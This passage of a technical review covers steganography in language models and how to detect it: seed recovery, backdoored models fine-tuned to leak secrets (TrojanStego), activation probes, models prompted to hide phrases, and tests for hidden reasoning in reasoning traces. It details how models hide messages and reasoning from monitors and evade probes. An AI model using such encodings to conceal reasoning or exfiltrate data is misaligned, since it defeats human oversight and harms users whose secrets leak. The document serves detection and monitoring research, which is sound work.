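One way to prevent it is to delete any candidate token that the receiver might misread and rescale the probabilities of the others. If the deleted tokens had a total probability of r, each remaining token becomes more likely by a factor of 1/(1 − r), and the deleted ones never appear. A cut-off such as top-p has the same effect if ordinary texts in the channel don't use it. If r is the same at every position, an innocent text of n tokens contains at least one forbidden token with probability

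1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

This is also the total variation distance between innocent texts and stegotexts of that length. The warden's best rule is to clear every text that contains a forbidden token and flag the rest. The table shows how long an innocent text must be to have a 95 per cent chance of containing a forbidden token. The second row assumes a value for r, because the real value depends on the model and the deletion rule.

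| Cause | Forbidden probability per token (r) | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit rounding | 0.0000017 | 1.76 million |
| Deleting ambiguous tokens | 0.001 | 2,995 |
| Top-p cut-off of 0.95 | 0.05 | 59 |

Yan and Murawaki (2025) found that tokens causing misreadings are rare, so a program needs to interfere with only a few choices. Their method checks the text at each step as the program writes, and its output was harder to detect than that of traditional methods.

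A sender can also avoid the distortion altogether by grouping tokens that the receiver might confuse and letting the message choose only between groups. A random number shared with the receiver then picks the token within the group. If "Hell" normally has a tenth of its group's probability, it still gets a tenth, so the text keeps the model's distribution. The only drawback is a smaller payload, because the choice within a group carries no message.

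### Texts that stop too soon

An ordinary answer ends when the model produces an end token, usually after a complete sentence. *STEALTH* notes that arithmetic coding, Meteor and Discop instead stop when they have hidden the last bit, and that iMEC stops when the receiver can be confident of the message. If sentences average 20 tokens, a text that stops at an arbitrary point has about a one in 20 chance of ending with a complete sentence. A warden could then catch about 95 per cent of these stegotexts by flagging those that end mid-sentence, without running any model. The false alarms would be innocent texts cut off by a length limit.

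In range coding, the sender can stop once the total surprisal of the text reaches the length of the message in bits. If a sender always hides 128 bits and stops there, all his texts have a total surprisal of about 128 bits, while the totals for innocent texts vary widely. A warden who has the model and the prompt can compute these totals. Several texts in a row with nearly the same total would be very suspicious, even though every word choice was normal.

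Yan and Murawaki's 2026 detector tests used texts of matched length, so they could not have revealed the unfinished endings.

The sender can fix this by continuing with ordinary sampling until the model ends the text, as SparSamp does. But the number of texts can still help a warden detect the message if the sender posts another one only when the message doesn't fit in the first. In *STEALTH*'s experiments, 37 of 600 messages needed a second comment. This gives the warden an advantage of at most about 0.06, which corresponds to an accuracy of 53 per cent. The sender can remove this advantage by always posting the same number of comments.

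### Using random numbers twice

Reusing random numbers can undermine even a scheme that otherwise preserves the distribution exactly, because several texts together look abnormal even though each looks normal alone.

Suppose a faulty program runs Discop with the same prompt and the same shared random numbers for every text. In the earlier example, token A has a probability of 0.7 and token B has 0.3. Depending on the first random number, the first token is either A for both possible message bits, or A for one bit and B for the other. Over many encrypted messages, the texts will begin with A either every time or about half the time. Ordinary sampling would produce A 70 per cent of the time, so the chance of 20 texts all beginning with A would be less than one in a thousand.

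To avoid this, the sender combines the key with a new number for each message. That number doesn't have to be secret, but he must never use it again.

### Seeds that are short enough to guess

Ordinary sampling software also uses a pseudorandom generator, which starts from a number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. In many programs the seed has only 32 bits, so there are about 4.3 billion possibilities. *Steganography Without Modification* (Mächtle, Sander and colleagues, 2026) showed that a computer can try them all and often recover the right one from the text.

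They used llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, which picks each token by where a random number lands on the line from 0 to 1. Someone who knows the prompt can reconstruct each token's stretch of the line, generate the random numbers for every possible seed, and count a hit whenever a number lands in the right stretch. The correct seed hits every time. A wrong seed hits each stretch only by chance, with a probability equal to that token's probability, so

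expected number of wrong seeds left = 2³² × the product of the token probabilities

At an average surprise of 1.75 bits per token, the expected number of wrong seeds that reproduce the text by chance falls below one after 19 tokens and below 0.001 after 24. Real texts often need more tokens because many of them are nearly certain, and almost every seed produces those.

Mächtle and colleagues tested 750 texts of up to 500 tokens from six models and recovered the seed for 84.5 per cent of them. Successful searches averaged 34 seconds on one graphics processor. The success rate was 97 per cent for English news stories but 57 per cent for code, which contains many predictable tokens. Some searches also ran out of time because the text could be split into tokens in too many ways.

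The search can also work without the prompt. The researchers reconstructed the stretches using an empty prompt, and the results overlapped the original stretches by 68 per cent on average. Prompts that GPT-4o guessed from the text did no better. Without the original prompt, the correct seed misses some tokens, so the test picks the seed with the most hits.

Identifying the correct seed takes a longer text. If a wrong seed hits half the time and the correct one 68 per cent of the time, then after 100 tokens the correct seed has about 68 hits, but the highest count among the 4.3 billion wrong seeds is about 80. After 600 tokens, the correct seed has about 408 hits and the highest count among the wrong seeds is about 375.

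At a temperature of 1.1, Mächtle and colleagues recovered almost no seeds from 100 tokens. With 600 to 800 tokens, they recovered every seed for most combinations of model and subject, and each search took about 12 seconds. In a separate test at a temperature of 0.1, the search always failed because the most likely token had nearly all the probability.

### Why finding a seed doesn't reveal a message

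A sender can hide a 32-bit message by using it as the software's random seed. The receiver reads the message by searching for the seed that produced the text. A warden can run the same search, but it finds the seeds of innocent texts from this software just as easily. If the sender encrypts the message, the result looks like any other random seed. The words also follow the software's ordinary distribution, so they give the warden no further evidence.

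The seed is useful evidence if the sender forgets to encrypt the message. Four lowercase letters take up 32 bits at eight bits each, and a random 32-bit seed would spell four such letters in only about one in 9,400 texts.

A short seed is much more dangerous when it serves as the secret key. Mächtle and colleagues point out that Meteor, Discop, SparSamp and Shimmer all rely on a shared seed. If a programmer gave one of them a 32-bit seed and no other secret, a warden could soon try every possible key. At the speed of the 12-second search, trying every 64-bit key would take about 1,600 years on one processor, or two months on 10,000. Trying every 128-bit key would take about 3 × 10²² years on one processor. A longer key therefore fixes the problem completely, but keeping the prompt secret does not, as the searches without a prompt show.

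Short seeds in ordinary software could even help a warden detect a sender who has a long key. If all the innocent texts in a channel come from software with 32-bit seeds, some seed reproduces each of them. Almost certainly, no such seed reproduces a reasonably long text made with a 128-bit key, so the warden could flag texts that no seed reproduces. The security proofs don't rule out this test because they compare stegotexts with truly random sampling, whereas this software can produce at most 4.3 billion different texts for a given prompt and settings.

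The warden would need to know the prompt and settings, and editing an innocent text could break the match. He would also need a better search, since the existing one failed on 15.5 per cent of texts that had a seed.

### When the warden expects different text

Even a faultless program can match the wrong distribution. One reason is that different graphics processors add long lists of numbers in different orders and round the results differently. *STEALTH* compared two Nvidia processors running the same models and found a total variation of 0.8 to 1.4 per cent per token. This difference stopped the receiver from decoding any message hidden with arithmetic coding or Discop.

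A sender and receiver can largely avoid disagreements between their computers by doing all the calculations in 64-bit arithmetic, but operators normally run language models with 16-bit numbers. A warden who has both versions of the model can tell which one wrote a large set of comments by comparing how probable each version makes the tokens. Sixty-four-bit text is suspicious in a channel where nobody else has a reason to use such slow and expensive settings, though it doesn't prove that there is a hidden message. Some newer schemes can avoid this trace because they work even when the two computers disagree slightly.

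Hardware differences also limit what the warden can detect. If the probabilities his processor computes differ from the sender's by a total variation of 1 per cent per token, Pinsker's inequality implies a divergence of at least 0.0003 bits, nearly twice what adaptive grouping caused on GPT-2. Some of these differences will average out over a long text, but a warden looking for very small traces would do better with the same hardware and number format as the sender.

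The gap between model-written and human text is much larger. Garces Arias, Sapargali and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 1.8 million texts from eight language models with 53 combinations of settings. They found that 8 to 18 per cent of the tokens people choose lie outside typical cut-offs, so a model with such a cut-off would never write them. Even at 8 per cent, if the tokens were independent, only about one human text in 4,000 would have no such token in its first 100, whereas every text from a model using the cut-off would have none.

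A scheme that preserves the model's distribution reproduces this difference exactly, so its texts stand out among human writing, as Discop's film reviews did. Larger models may not solve the problem. Garces Arias and colleagues found no strong link between a model's size and how easy its text was to detect, and the cut-off settings explained most of the variation. Looser settings could bring the text closer to human writing, but the settings that made text hard to detect often made it incoherent.

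Improving the hiding program can't fix this, because the program already copies the model perfectly. The sender would need a model that writes like the people in the channel, or a channel where machine-written text is normal, such as a chatbot's answers.

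## What changes when the model itself hides the message?

A model can hide a message without an outside program if someone trains or prompts it to. The warden then can't run the suspect model to learn what innocent text looks like. But the message is now part of the model's input, so if he has access to the model's internal activations, he can look for it there.

### Models trained to leak

A company that doesn't want to send confidential documents to an outside provider can download an open model and run it on its own computers. *TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) examines what could happen if the model's publisher had trained it to leak. When the company uses the model to write emails or reports, the model hides part of its input in them. The publisher can then read the hidden message in whatever the company sends out, without access to the company's computers.

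The publisher teaches the model to hide messages by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on new examples. Meier and colleagues divided the model's vocabulary into two halves, one standing for 0 and the other for 1, and trained models on about 400,000 answers whose tokens encoded a four-letter (32-bit) key from the prompt. The trained models picked tokens from the correct half without any outside program. A version of Llama with 8 billion parameters got all 32 bits of previously unseen keys right 87 per cent of the time on familiar prompts and 56 per cent of the time on new ones.

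This is the fixed-bin method with two bins, and it leaves the same kind of trace. Even where the original model gives one token nearly all the probability, the hidden bit requires a different token about half the time.

Three human judges read 200 texts one at a time, half of them from a trained model, and their majority verdict was right about 80 per cent of the time. When they saw texts from the original and trained models side by side, they picked out the trained model's text 91 per cent of the time for Llama and 86 per cent for Ministral, another small open model. They mentioned odd spellings and capital letters. The judges knew that some of the texts were compromised, so an ordinary reader would probably do worse. Still, the people who judged range coding for Yan and Murawaki also knew what to look for, and they did no better than guessing.

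The company can also destroy the hidden channel without detecting it first. When Meier and colleagues fine-tuned their models again on about 1,500 harmless examples, the share of correct bits fell from 96 to 65 per cent and no complete key got through. After 7,000 examples, the bits were no more accurate than random guesses. Paraphrasing the output also works, because each replaced token has an even chance of giving the wrong bit, and an added or deleted word shifts all the bits after it.

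### Why a shifted distribution proves little

A warden who suspects a fine-tuned model could download the original and measure the KL divergence between the two models' token probabilities. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas (2026), in *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space*, argue that this comparison is misleading because harmless fine-tuning also changes the probabilities. A model trained to write legal letters will differ from the original whether or not it leaks.

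The right reference would be a model with the same harmless training but no hidden channel. Usually only the publisher, who is the suspect, could supply one. Using any other model as the reference creates a severe form of cover-source mismatch, and collecting more text only makes the warden more certain of a difference he already expected.

Westphal and colleagues also calculate how small the shift could be in principle. Suppose the original model gives its two most likely tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and the software always writes the most probable token. To write the second token instead, fine-tuning has to raise its probability until it at least ties with the first. The smallest change that does this sets both to the same value and rescales everything to sum to one:

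Z = 2 × √(0.5 × 0.3) + 0.2 ≈ 0.975

D = log₂(1/Z) ≈ 0.037 bits

Both tokens end up with a probability of about 0.40. The paper applies this figure to a scheme with 1,024 groups of tokens, in which each token would carry 10 bits. It concludes that a large payload can cause a very small shift.

That conclusion is too strong. The calculation assumes that the model's second choice belongs to the group the message requires, which would rarely happen with 1,024 groups. If the best token in the required group had a probability of 0.001 and no other token outside the top two exceeded 0.05, the smallest possible shift would be about 1.5 bits, or 40 times as large. The paper's lower limit for perplexity has a similar weakness. It never rises above 2, however many bits of the message each token carries, but a real model's perplexity may be far higher.

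Distribution tests have a practical problem even without these limits. In the researchers' experiments, which hid one bit per token, divergence and perplexity rose well above the theoretical minimum, but the researchers judged most of the increases to be within the range that heavy fine-tuning normally causes. If they are right, a warden can't tell from the size of the shift whether a model leaks, and needs a test that responds to the secret itself.

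### Looking for the secret inside the model

A language model passes each token through a series of layers, and each layer produces a new list of numbers, called activations. In the 8-billion version of Llama, every layer produces 4,096 numbers per token. An activation probe is a simple classifier that someone trains on these lists to find out what information they contain. Westphal and colleagues used probes as follows:

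1. They made up 1,000 four-letter secrets and added each one to a simple request, such as a request for a short story.
2. They had the suspect model write 32 tokens in response to each prompt and recorded the activations at four evenly spaced layers.
3. They trained probes on 800 of the responses to predict the secret from the activations, and tested them on the other 200.
4. They repeated the whole procedure with the original, unmodified model.

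The last step is essential because the secret is in the prompt. Even when a model isn't hiding a message, its activations contain some information about the prompt, so only the difference between the two models is evidence.

One kind of probe predicts the hidden bit at each of the 32 positions. At the final layer, it was right 95 to 100 per cent of the time for most of the fine-tuned models, compared with about 60 per cent for the unmodified ones. In the middle layers, the two groups differed little. This is plausible because the model computes its next-token probabilities directly from the final layer. But the warden must know the code to use this probe, and anyone who knows which half each token belongs to can read the bits directly from the text.

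The other kind is more useful because it doesn't require the code. It compresses the activations from all 32 positions into 256 numbers, then uses a linear formula to predict a list of numbers that represents the letters of the secret. The score is the cosine similarity between the predicted list and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. At the final layer, the fine-tuned models scored higher than the original ones, although the gap was less clear for one version of Ministral. The gap remained when a quarter of the training data was ordinary instructions. In one such case, the original model scored 0.18 and the fine-tuned one scored 0.51.

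The researchers also trained models to hide a scrambled version of the secret that nobody could decode from the text. The secret probe can still work in this case. For one code, its score on Llama rose from 0.34 for the original model to 0.42 or 0.49 for the fine-tuned models, depending on the type of fine-tuning. One version of Ministral showed no increase. The bit probes did much worse and detected the hiding in only three of eight cases.

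The paper's best-known figure is that probes detect the secret with "up to 33% higher accuracy" in fine-tuned models. This compares how well probes predict the secret when trained on a fine-tuned model and when trained on the original. It doesn't measure how many leaking models the probes catch or how well they separate stegotexts from covertexts.

The baseline is an unmodified model, but harmless fine-tuning might also make a secret easier to read from the activations. This could happen, for example, if a company trained a model to repeat customers' reference numbers in its replies. The objection to distribution tests therefore applies to probes too, though probably less strongly, because a probe measures information about one particular secret and not every change in the model. To check, a warden would need scores from many harmlessly fine-tuned models.

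### Detection that survives an attacker's precautions

In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) turned this comparison into a test by setting a fixed threshold at each of the four layers, which the unmodified model would exceed only 5 per cent of the time. They flagged a suspect model only if it exceeded all four thresholds. They tested five fine-tuned models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, using the linear secret probe and a small neural network that predicted the same thing.

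Each type of probe flagged four of the five models. The linear probe missed a version of Qwen, and the network missed Llama, so together they caught all five. Using both can raise the false-positive rate, because either probe could wrongly flag a model that hides no messages. As in the earlier study, the rate refers to unmodified models, so a company can't assume that only 5 per cent of harmlessly fine-tuned models would be flagged.

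The study also found that an attacker who prepares for such probes can produce models that both probes miss, so a model that passes them may still be hiding messages.

Changing the test prompts restored detection for all five of these models. The researchers used a single template, "Can you help me [DO] my [THING]?", in place of varied requests, and changed only the task and the secret. Differences in wording and structure between varied requests make it harder for a probe to isolate the effect of the secret. As the researchers replaced more and more of a varied set of 2,000 prompts with prompts from the template, the leaking models' scores rose clearly above those of the original models. The models were still leaking during the test, and 52 to 77 per cent of the secrets came through complete.

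Another test kept the whole prompt fixed and changed only the secret. Even the unmodified models' activations revealed a lot about the secret in that test, so a high score is not suspicious in itself. The warden has to compare it with the original model's score on exactly the same prompts. The results also cover only short secrets and one type of attack, so they don't show whether the template would still work against an attacker who expected it.

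### What a probe requires

The conference summary of *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* says the defender needs full access to the model. A company that runs an open model on its own computers has this access, but a customer who uses a chatbot over the internet does not. The defender also needs a trustworthy copy of the original model for comparison.

The warden also has to guess what kind of information the model leaks. In both studies, the test prompts presented the secret in the same format as the training prompts, for example after the word "secret", which a real warden wouldn't know. Meier and colleagues found that replacing "Key" with "Password" or "Secret" made little difference to their models, so a rough guess may be good enough. But when they placed the key in the middle of a long passage, the share of correct bits fell from 96 to 71 per cent. A probe with the wrong kind of prompt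 might find nothing because the model wasn't hiding anything at the time.

A positive result applies only to the model, so the company can't use it to find out which of last year's reports leaked something, or what they leaked. The result also doesn't prove that the information in the activations ever reached the output.

Probes can't replace text analysis for steered sampling, because the model never receives the message. If the model processes the same prompt and text, its activations are the same whether the sampler used a message or random numbers to pick the tokens.

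### Models told to hide a message

Hiding a message may not require any training. The user gives the model a message and asks it to work the message into an ordinary answer. Yan and colleagues list the shift from altering covertexts to hiding messages by prompt alone as one of the five main changes that large language models have brought to the field.

*Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) studied 7,200 such answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each prompt contained an everyday request, a private phrase of up to 20 characters and one of six codes. The model had to answer the request and hide the phrase in its answer so that another copy of itself could read it. Two of the codes specified where the letters should go, such as at the beginning of each sentence. The other four only explained how to convert the phrase into other symbols, such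 as ones and zeros, and left the model to decide where to put them.

Some models wrote the symbols out. With Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few other characters, Claude included the complete coded string in 352 of 400 answers. None of Gemini's 400 answers to the binary instructions contained the phrase as a string of ones and zeros, yet when Gemini read its own answers, it recovered the phrase from 331 of them.

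Many of these messages were encoded in the lengths of the words. One answer, which hides the phrase "serene lakes", begins "That old union was soon made the first". The words have 4, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 3 and 5 letters. Writing 0 for each even length and 1 for each odd length gives 01110011, the ASCII code for the letter "s". The answer's 96 words encode all 12 characters of the phrase, including the space.

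Tailor and colleagues found six patterns of this kind, none of which were in the instructions. Hexadecimal, which appears in the table, is a way of writing numbers with 16 different digits instead of the usual ten.

| Code in the instructions | Pattern in the answer | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | Even or odd word length | 158 |
| Binary | First letter of each word in A–M or N–Z | 163 |
| Hexadecimal | First letter's position in the alphabet | 146 |
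| Hexadecimal | Word length | 38 |
| Base64 | First character of each word | 14 |
| Letter substitution | First letter of each word | 187 |

In total, 706 answers contained the phrase in one of these patterns, and Gemini wrote 675 of them. The match was exact in 507 of the 706 answers. In the other 199, the letters matched but the spaces, punctuation or capitals did not.

The program that found these matches was given each phrase in advance. It extracted symbols from the answer in several ways, decoded them and checked whether the known phrase was among the results. It was not a blind detector, so a warden could not expect a detection rate of 706 in 7,200.

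With so many ways to extract symbols, some matches could be coincidences. To check, the researchers searched 1,500 of the answers for phrases that belonged to other answers, and found none. This result is compatible with a chance-match rate of up to about 0.2 per cent, or about 14 in 7,200 answers, so coincidence can't explain the 706 matches. The researchers caution that a match doesn't prove the model chose that pattern deliberately. They also found some of the patterns by examining the same answers, so the counts may not carry over to new ones.

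The study also included a blind test, in which an AI monitor was given only the request and the answer and rated how suspicious the answer looked. For Gemini's word-length messages, the monitor's AUROC was 0.98. Such a high score is unsurprising because the code restricts every word, and the "serene lakes" answer soon reaches phrases like "huge gains via huge news deals made now". For messages that used A–M and N–Z, the AUROC was only 0.72, but the two groups of answers dealt with different requests, which may explain part of the gap. In a wider test, the AUROC fell below 0.5 for some codes that fixed only a few words, so the monitor tended to rate ordinary answers as more suspicious than those with hidden messages.

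### Searching for known codes

A warden who doesn't know the phrase can still try every code on a list and check whether any of them produces readable text. For example, if the first letters of the sentences spell out the message, a monitor that judges the quality of the prose may miss it, but a short program that lists those letters will reveal it.

A readable result is more convincing the longer it is. Suppose the even and odd word lengths in an innocent text behave like coin tosses, which is only roughly true. Any given stretch of 32 words then has about a 1 in 8,100 chance of decoding to four lowercase letters or spaces. A 200-word text has 169 possible starting points, and the warden has to try each one twice because he doesn't know whether even means 0 or 1. About 4 per cent of innocent texts would therefore contain such a run, though it would seldom spell a word. Fewer than one innocent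 text in a billion would contain a run of 12 characters, the length of "serene lakes".

Every code the warden adds to the list makes an accidental match more likely. If he tried 100 times as many codes, most innocent texts would contain some meaningless run of four letters, but a readable phrase of 12 characters would still be very strong evidence.

An ordinary program is better suited to this search than a language model. Given the same 158 messages encoded in word lengths, Gemini recovered 157, GPT-5.4-mini 19 and Claude one. Neither GPT-5.4-mini nor Claude copied out the bits correctly in any of 12 tests, even when told exactly how to extract them and where the message began and ended. Given the correct bits, GPT-5.4-mini decoded all 12 messages and Claude decoded 11. Their difficulty was counting letters, which a program does without error.

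A program that searches for a list of codes will miss any code that isn't on the list. Before Tailor and colleagues added the six patterns, their program found the phrase in 43 per cent of Gemini's answers, the lowest share of the three models. Afterwards it found the phrase in 71 per cent of the same answers, the highest share. Even with the longer list, there were 946 answers in which the program found the phrase neither in code nor in plain view, although the receiving model had recovered it from each of them.

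These 946 answers don't necessarily contain unknown codes, because a receiving model may get part of a phrase from the text and guess the rest. When the researchers changed a single character of the hidden phrase, Gemini returned the original phrase in 44 of 58 cases. For example, it still answered "media molds us" after they changed the phrase to "meeia molds us". The receivers also recovered many phrases from answers in which the model had misplaced some of the sentence initials. A program that requires an exact match will miss such messages, but allowing looser matches will produce more false alarms.

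Encryption defeats the search even when the code is on the list, because decoding an encrypted message yields random-looking characters, as decoding an innocent text does. A secret key that determines what each token stands for has a similar effect. *TrojanStego* split the vocabulary into even- and odd-numbered tokens, so anyone who guessed the rule could read the bits. Westphal, Navaie and Rosas made the split depend on a secret random number. To read those messages, a warden would have to find the number or work out the split from many examples, and a list of known codes would not help him.

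## Can steganalysis find hidden reasoning in a model's reasoning trace?

In hidden reasoning, a model works on one problem in a reasoning trace that seems to be about another. The model uses the hidden content itself, whereas a message hidden in an answer is usually meant for another reader.

### Where a model's reasoning can go

Suppose a model has to track whether a coin shows heads or tails through a series of flips, and a monitor reads the model's reasoning trace. The table shows how hidden reasoning differs from four behaviours that people often confuse with it.

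| Behaviour | In the coin example | What the text contains |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning | The trace seems to plan a holiday, but its wording also records each state of the coin, and the model reads that record to work out the next state | Hidden steps that the model needs |
| Message passing | The prompt gives the final state, and the model hides it in the text for someone else | A hidden fact |
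| Illegible reasoning | The model tracks the coin in strange symbols | Steps in an obvious code |
| Unfaithful explanation | The trace gives a tidy argument that isn't how the model reached its answer | Possibly nothing hidden |
| Internal computation | The model tracks the coin without writing anything about it | Nothing to find |

Steganalysis can find real reasoning that is missing from a model's visible argument only if the model has hidden it in the words. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

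A hidden pattern in a trace doesn't prove that the model reasons with it, because the model may have found the answer internally and then encoded it in the trace. *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision* (Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues, 2025) therefore requires the text to be "load-bearing", meaning that the model uses those particular words to reach its answer.

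### No sample of innocent traces

As Anwar and colleagues argue, a warden can't collect a reliable sample of innocent traces without already having a working detector. If the suspect model habitually hides its reasoning, a sample of its own traces will contain hidden reasoning too. Traces from another model are a poor substitute because normal reasoning varies widely between models and training methods.

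Many researchers instead ask a language model whether a trace looks suspicious or illegible. This method also relies on some idea of what is normal, so it can miss hidden content that looks ordinary and flag harmless side effects of training that look odd. OpenAI's o3, for example, sometimes uses strange wording in its traces, and Anwar and colleagues consider it unclear whether this is harmless or an attempt at encoded reasoning.

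Some text-based tests are still possible despite this objection. A warden can search for known codes, which only requires knowing how often a readable phrase turns up by chance. He can also compare traces from before and after a round of training, though harmless training changes them too. But if the hidden reasoning were perfectly secure in Cachin's sense, even an ideal sample of innocent traces wouldn't help him detect it.

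### Comparing what two models gain from a trace

One alternative to steganalysis is to look inside the model, using activation probes or the interpretability tools explored in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability* (2025). Anwar and colleagues instead look at the trace's effects, since hidden reasoning should help a model that can read it more than a model that can't.

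They call this help usable information, and measure it by how much a trace improves a model's score on a task. A French text may contain the answer to a question, but it has no usable information for a model that knows no French. The test has four steps:

1. The auditor chooses a task with known answers. It can be the question the trace was about, or something else the trace might reveal, such as a secret.
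2. The suspect model, called the receiver, does the task without the trace and then with it. It has to answer immediately, so it can't write out the reasoning again.
3. A trusted model, called the sentinel, does the same. It should be about as capable as the receiver but not know the code.
4. The auditor compares the two improvements.

gain = score with the trace − score without it

steganographic gap = receiver's gain − sentinel's gain

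normalised gap = steganographic gap / receiver's gain

Suppose both models score 50 per cent without the trace. With it, the receiver scores 90 per cent and the sentinel 60 per cent. Their gains are 40 and 10 points, so the gap is 30 points. The normalised gap is 30/40, or 0.75, which means the sentinel misses three-quarters of the receiver's gain. If the trace were in plain English, both models should score about 90 per cent, and the gap would be close to zero.

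If a text is equally likely to carry a message or not, and the task is to say which, the normalised gap is 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation. This is because a receiver that always recognises its own code gains 50 percentage points over guessing, while the best possible detector gains half the TV. The gap would be 0.73 for the crude two-bit code, which had a TV of 0.27, and 1, the maximum, for a perfectly secure scheme. The auditor can see this gap only because he has a model that can read the code.

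### Experiments with the gap

Anwar and colleagues first simulated hidden reasoning. Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, wrote reasoning for school mathematics problems and then, as the receiver, used that reasoning. The sentinel was given the same reasoning, but with some words encoded in a simple letter-substitution cipher. The table gives results for two sentinels, one identical to the receiver and one smaller model from the same family. All figures are percentage points, and the receiver's gain was always 58 or 59.

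| Words in cipher | Identical sentinel's gain | Gap | Smaller sentinel's gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | −1.0 | 77.9 | −19.1 |
| 25% | 53.4 | 5.2 | 60.7 | −2.5 |
| 50% | 34.9 | 23.9 | 34.1 | 24.6 |
| All | 0 | 59.2 | 0 | 58.9 |

With an identical sentinel, the gap grew steadily as the trace became harder to read. This shows the measure works as intended, but the researchers created the difference themselves by giving the two models different texts.

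In a more realistic test, small models were trained to track coin flips using code words. For a model with four code words, the normalised gap was 0.92 against a sentinel with none of them, 0.29 against a sentinel with two, and about zero against an identical model.

They also trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in a cipher while it planted a backdoor in a computer program. The auditing task was to find the secret input that triggered the backdoor. After 4,000 training examples, the trace improved the receiver's success rate by 88 points, an ordinary GPT-4.1's by 81, and the newer GPT-5's by only 45. Perhaps GPT-5 gained less because GPT-4.1 shares habits with the model that wrote the cipher, or because GPT-5 has stricter safety training.

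In another test, Anwar and colleagues trained models to summarise loan applications and hide the applicant's nationality in the summary. In this made-up data, nationality determined the decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only about 70 per cent of the time. They tested six versions, which hid the signal in the layout, the wording or the presentation of the facts. The receiver made the right decision every time, while a sentinel trained on ordinary summaries was right 48 to 74 per cent of the time. All six signals therefore produced a clear gap between receiver and sentinel, of 27 to 52 points.

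The gap doesn't detect a signal that any capable reader can use. One model learned to indicate the expected decision through the tone of its summaries, and the model and an untrained sentinel then both predicted the decision correctly 88 per cent of the time.

### When the sentinel is simply weaker

A sentinel can gain less from a trace than the receiver does because it reads poorly, even if the trace hides nothing. Anwar and colleagues give an example with no hidden message. A noisy measurement lets a competent receiver guess a coin's state correctly 69 per cent of the time. A sentinel that always gives the same answer is right 50 per cent of the time, with or without the measurement, so the normalised gap is 1.

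A sentinel that reads the trace poorly makes the gap too large, but one that is weak at the task itself can make it too small and hide a real gap. In the mathematics test, the smaller model solved 15 per cent of the problems without the trace, compared with 32 per cent for the receiver, so it had more to gain from any readable reasoning. With a quarter of the words in cipher, the gap measured with the smaller model was still negative, while the gap measured with the identical sentinel was already positive.

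Unfamiliar style has a similar effect. In one of the loan tests, the sentinel approved almost every application because the summaries didn't resemble the ones in its training. When the researchers told it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose from 48 to 65 per cent. The unfamiliar style had caused about a third of the original gap.

Anwar and colleagues recommend using several sentinels of different abilities. A gap that remains with very capable sentinels is stronger evidence of a code, but the auditor still has to decide how large a gap is suspicious. In the loan tests, the researchers could check the sentinel on summaries that they knew contained no signal. For real traces, that check would require a sample known to be innocent, and they proposed the gap because they lacked such a sample. The auditor has to calibrate only one score rather than a whole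 distribution of texts, which makes the need for an innocent sample less severe but doesn't remove it.

The choice of task also matters. When the researchers enciphered every word in a set of exam answers but left the numbers readable, the sentinel lost only 2.5 of its 26.6 points of gain on the exam questions. It lost its entire gain of 37 points when the task was to spot remarks about being tested, which the researchers had planted in the same traces. Anwar and colleagues also proved that, for any finite list of auditing tasks, some hidden message would produce no gap on any of them. A longer list still helps, because hidden content must be irrelevant to every task on the list to avoid producing a gap.

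A message may also become useful only later, or only when combined with a fact that the audit leaves out. A receiver that deliberately did badly in the audit would also shrink the gap.

### How well can models hide their reasoning?

Training can produce encoded reasoning that nobody asked for. Skaf and colleagues rewarded small models for correct answers and penalised certain words in their traces. The models replaced those words with other symbols and otherwise reasoned as before. When the researchers penalised some of the characters' names in a task about stories, a model also replaced names it had never seen in training.

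To test whether the model relied on one of these codes, the researchers started its coin-flip traces with a fixed symbol, which was often the wrong one. Accuracy fell from 98 per cent to about 55, close to guessing. Starting the trace without a symbol left accuracy at 98 per cent, so the model was using the symbols to track the coin. But the monitor only searched for listed words, and only one of three final training runs on the coin task succeeded. Schulz and colleagues don't count the result as steganographic reasoning, because the model didn't disguise its subject.

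*NEST* (Karpov, 2026) tests for hidden reasoning in a stricter sense. Karpov asked five Claude and GPT models to answer an everyday question while using the first letters of their sentences to solve an arithmetic problem or a maze. Each model could nearly always solve its problems with open reasoning but rarely without any. To rule out internal computation, Karpov also had each model write 400 full stops before answering the same problems.

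An attempt counted as a success only if the hidden answer was correct, the monitor missed it, and the model failed both when it answered directly and when it wrote full stops. The success rate was at most 11 per cent for any combination of model and task, and zero for most. Of the 236 problems on which only hidden reasoning or only full stops worked, full stops worked on 211, including 128 with Claude Opus 4.6. Some models apparently benefit more from time to compute internally than from trying to reason in code.

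Karpov gave 34 models an easier test, message passing, in which they only had to hide a given series of numbers. A model that can't do this can't reason in the same code either. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, hiding 92 per cent of the numbers correctly when the series had four digits in total, but only 29 per cent with 16 digits and 12 per cent with 50.

Schulz and colleagues tried three ways of teaching models to hide a running calculation: giving them examples in the prompt, rewarding them for success (reinforcement learning), and fine-tuning them on finished examples. The last column of the table is for the knapsack task, in which the visible work is trying different ways to pack a bag.

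| Teaching method | Message passing | Illegible reasoning | Hidden reasoning | Hidden reasoning, knapsack task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | Accurate and inconspicuous in several cases | Helped only GPT-5.5 | Helped no model | Helped one of nine models |
| Reinforcement learning | Learned in about 100 steps | Learned almost at once | 69% of values correct after 760 steps (guessing gives 50%) | Learned in about 20 steps |
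| Fine-tuning | Learned in 300–2,100 steps | Learned within 200 steps | Learned in 900–10,200 steps in six of 11 cases | Learned much faster than on other tasks |

In the failed attempts, the first few values were usually correct and the rest were no better than guesses. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those first values internally and then wrote them down. In the successful attempts, the researchers changed one value in the model's trace to test whether the model was using the recorded values. When they changed a value beyond the first three or four positions, no model returned to the correct sequence. Most carried the error forward, and the others lost track of the sequence.

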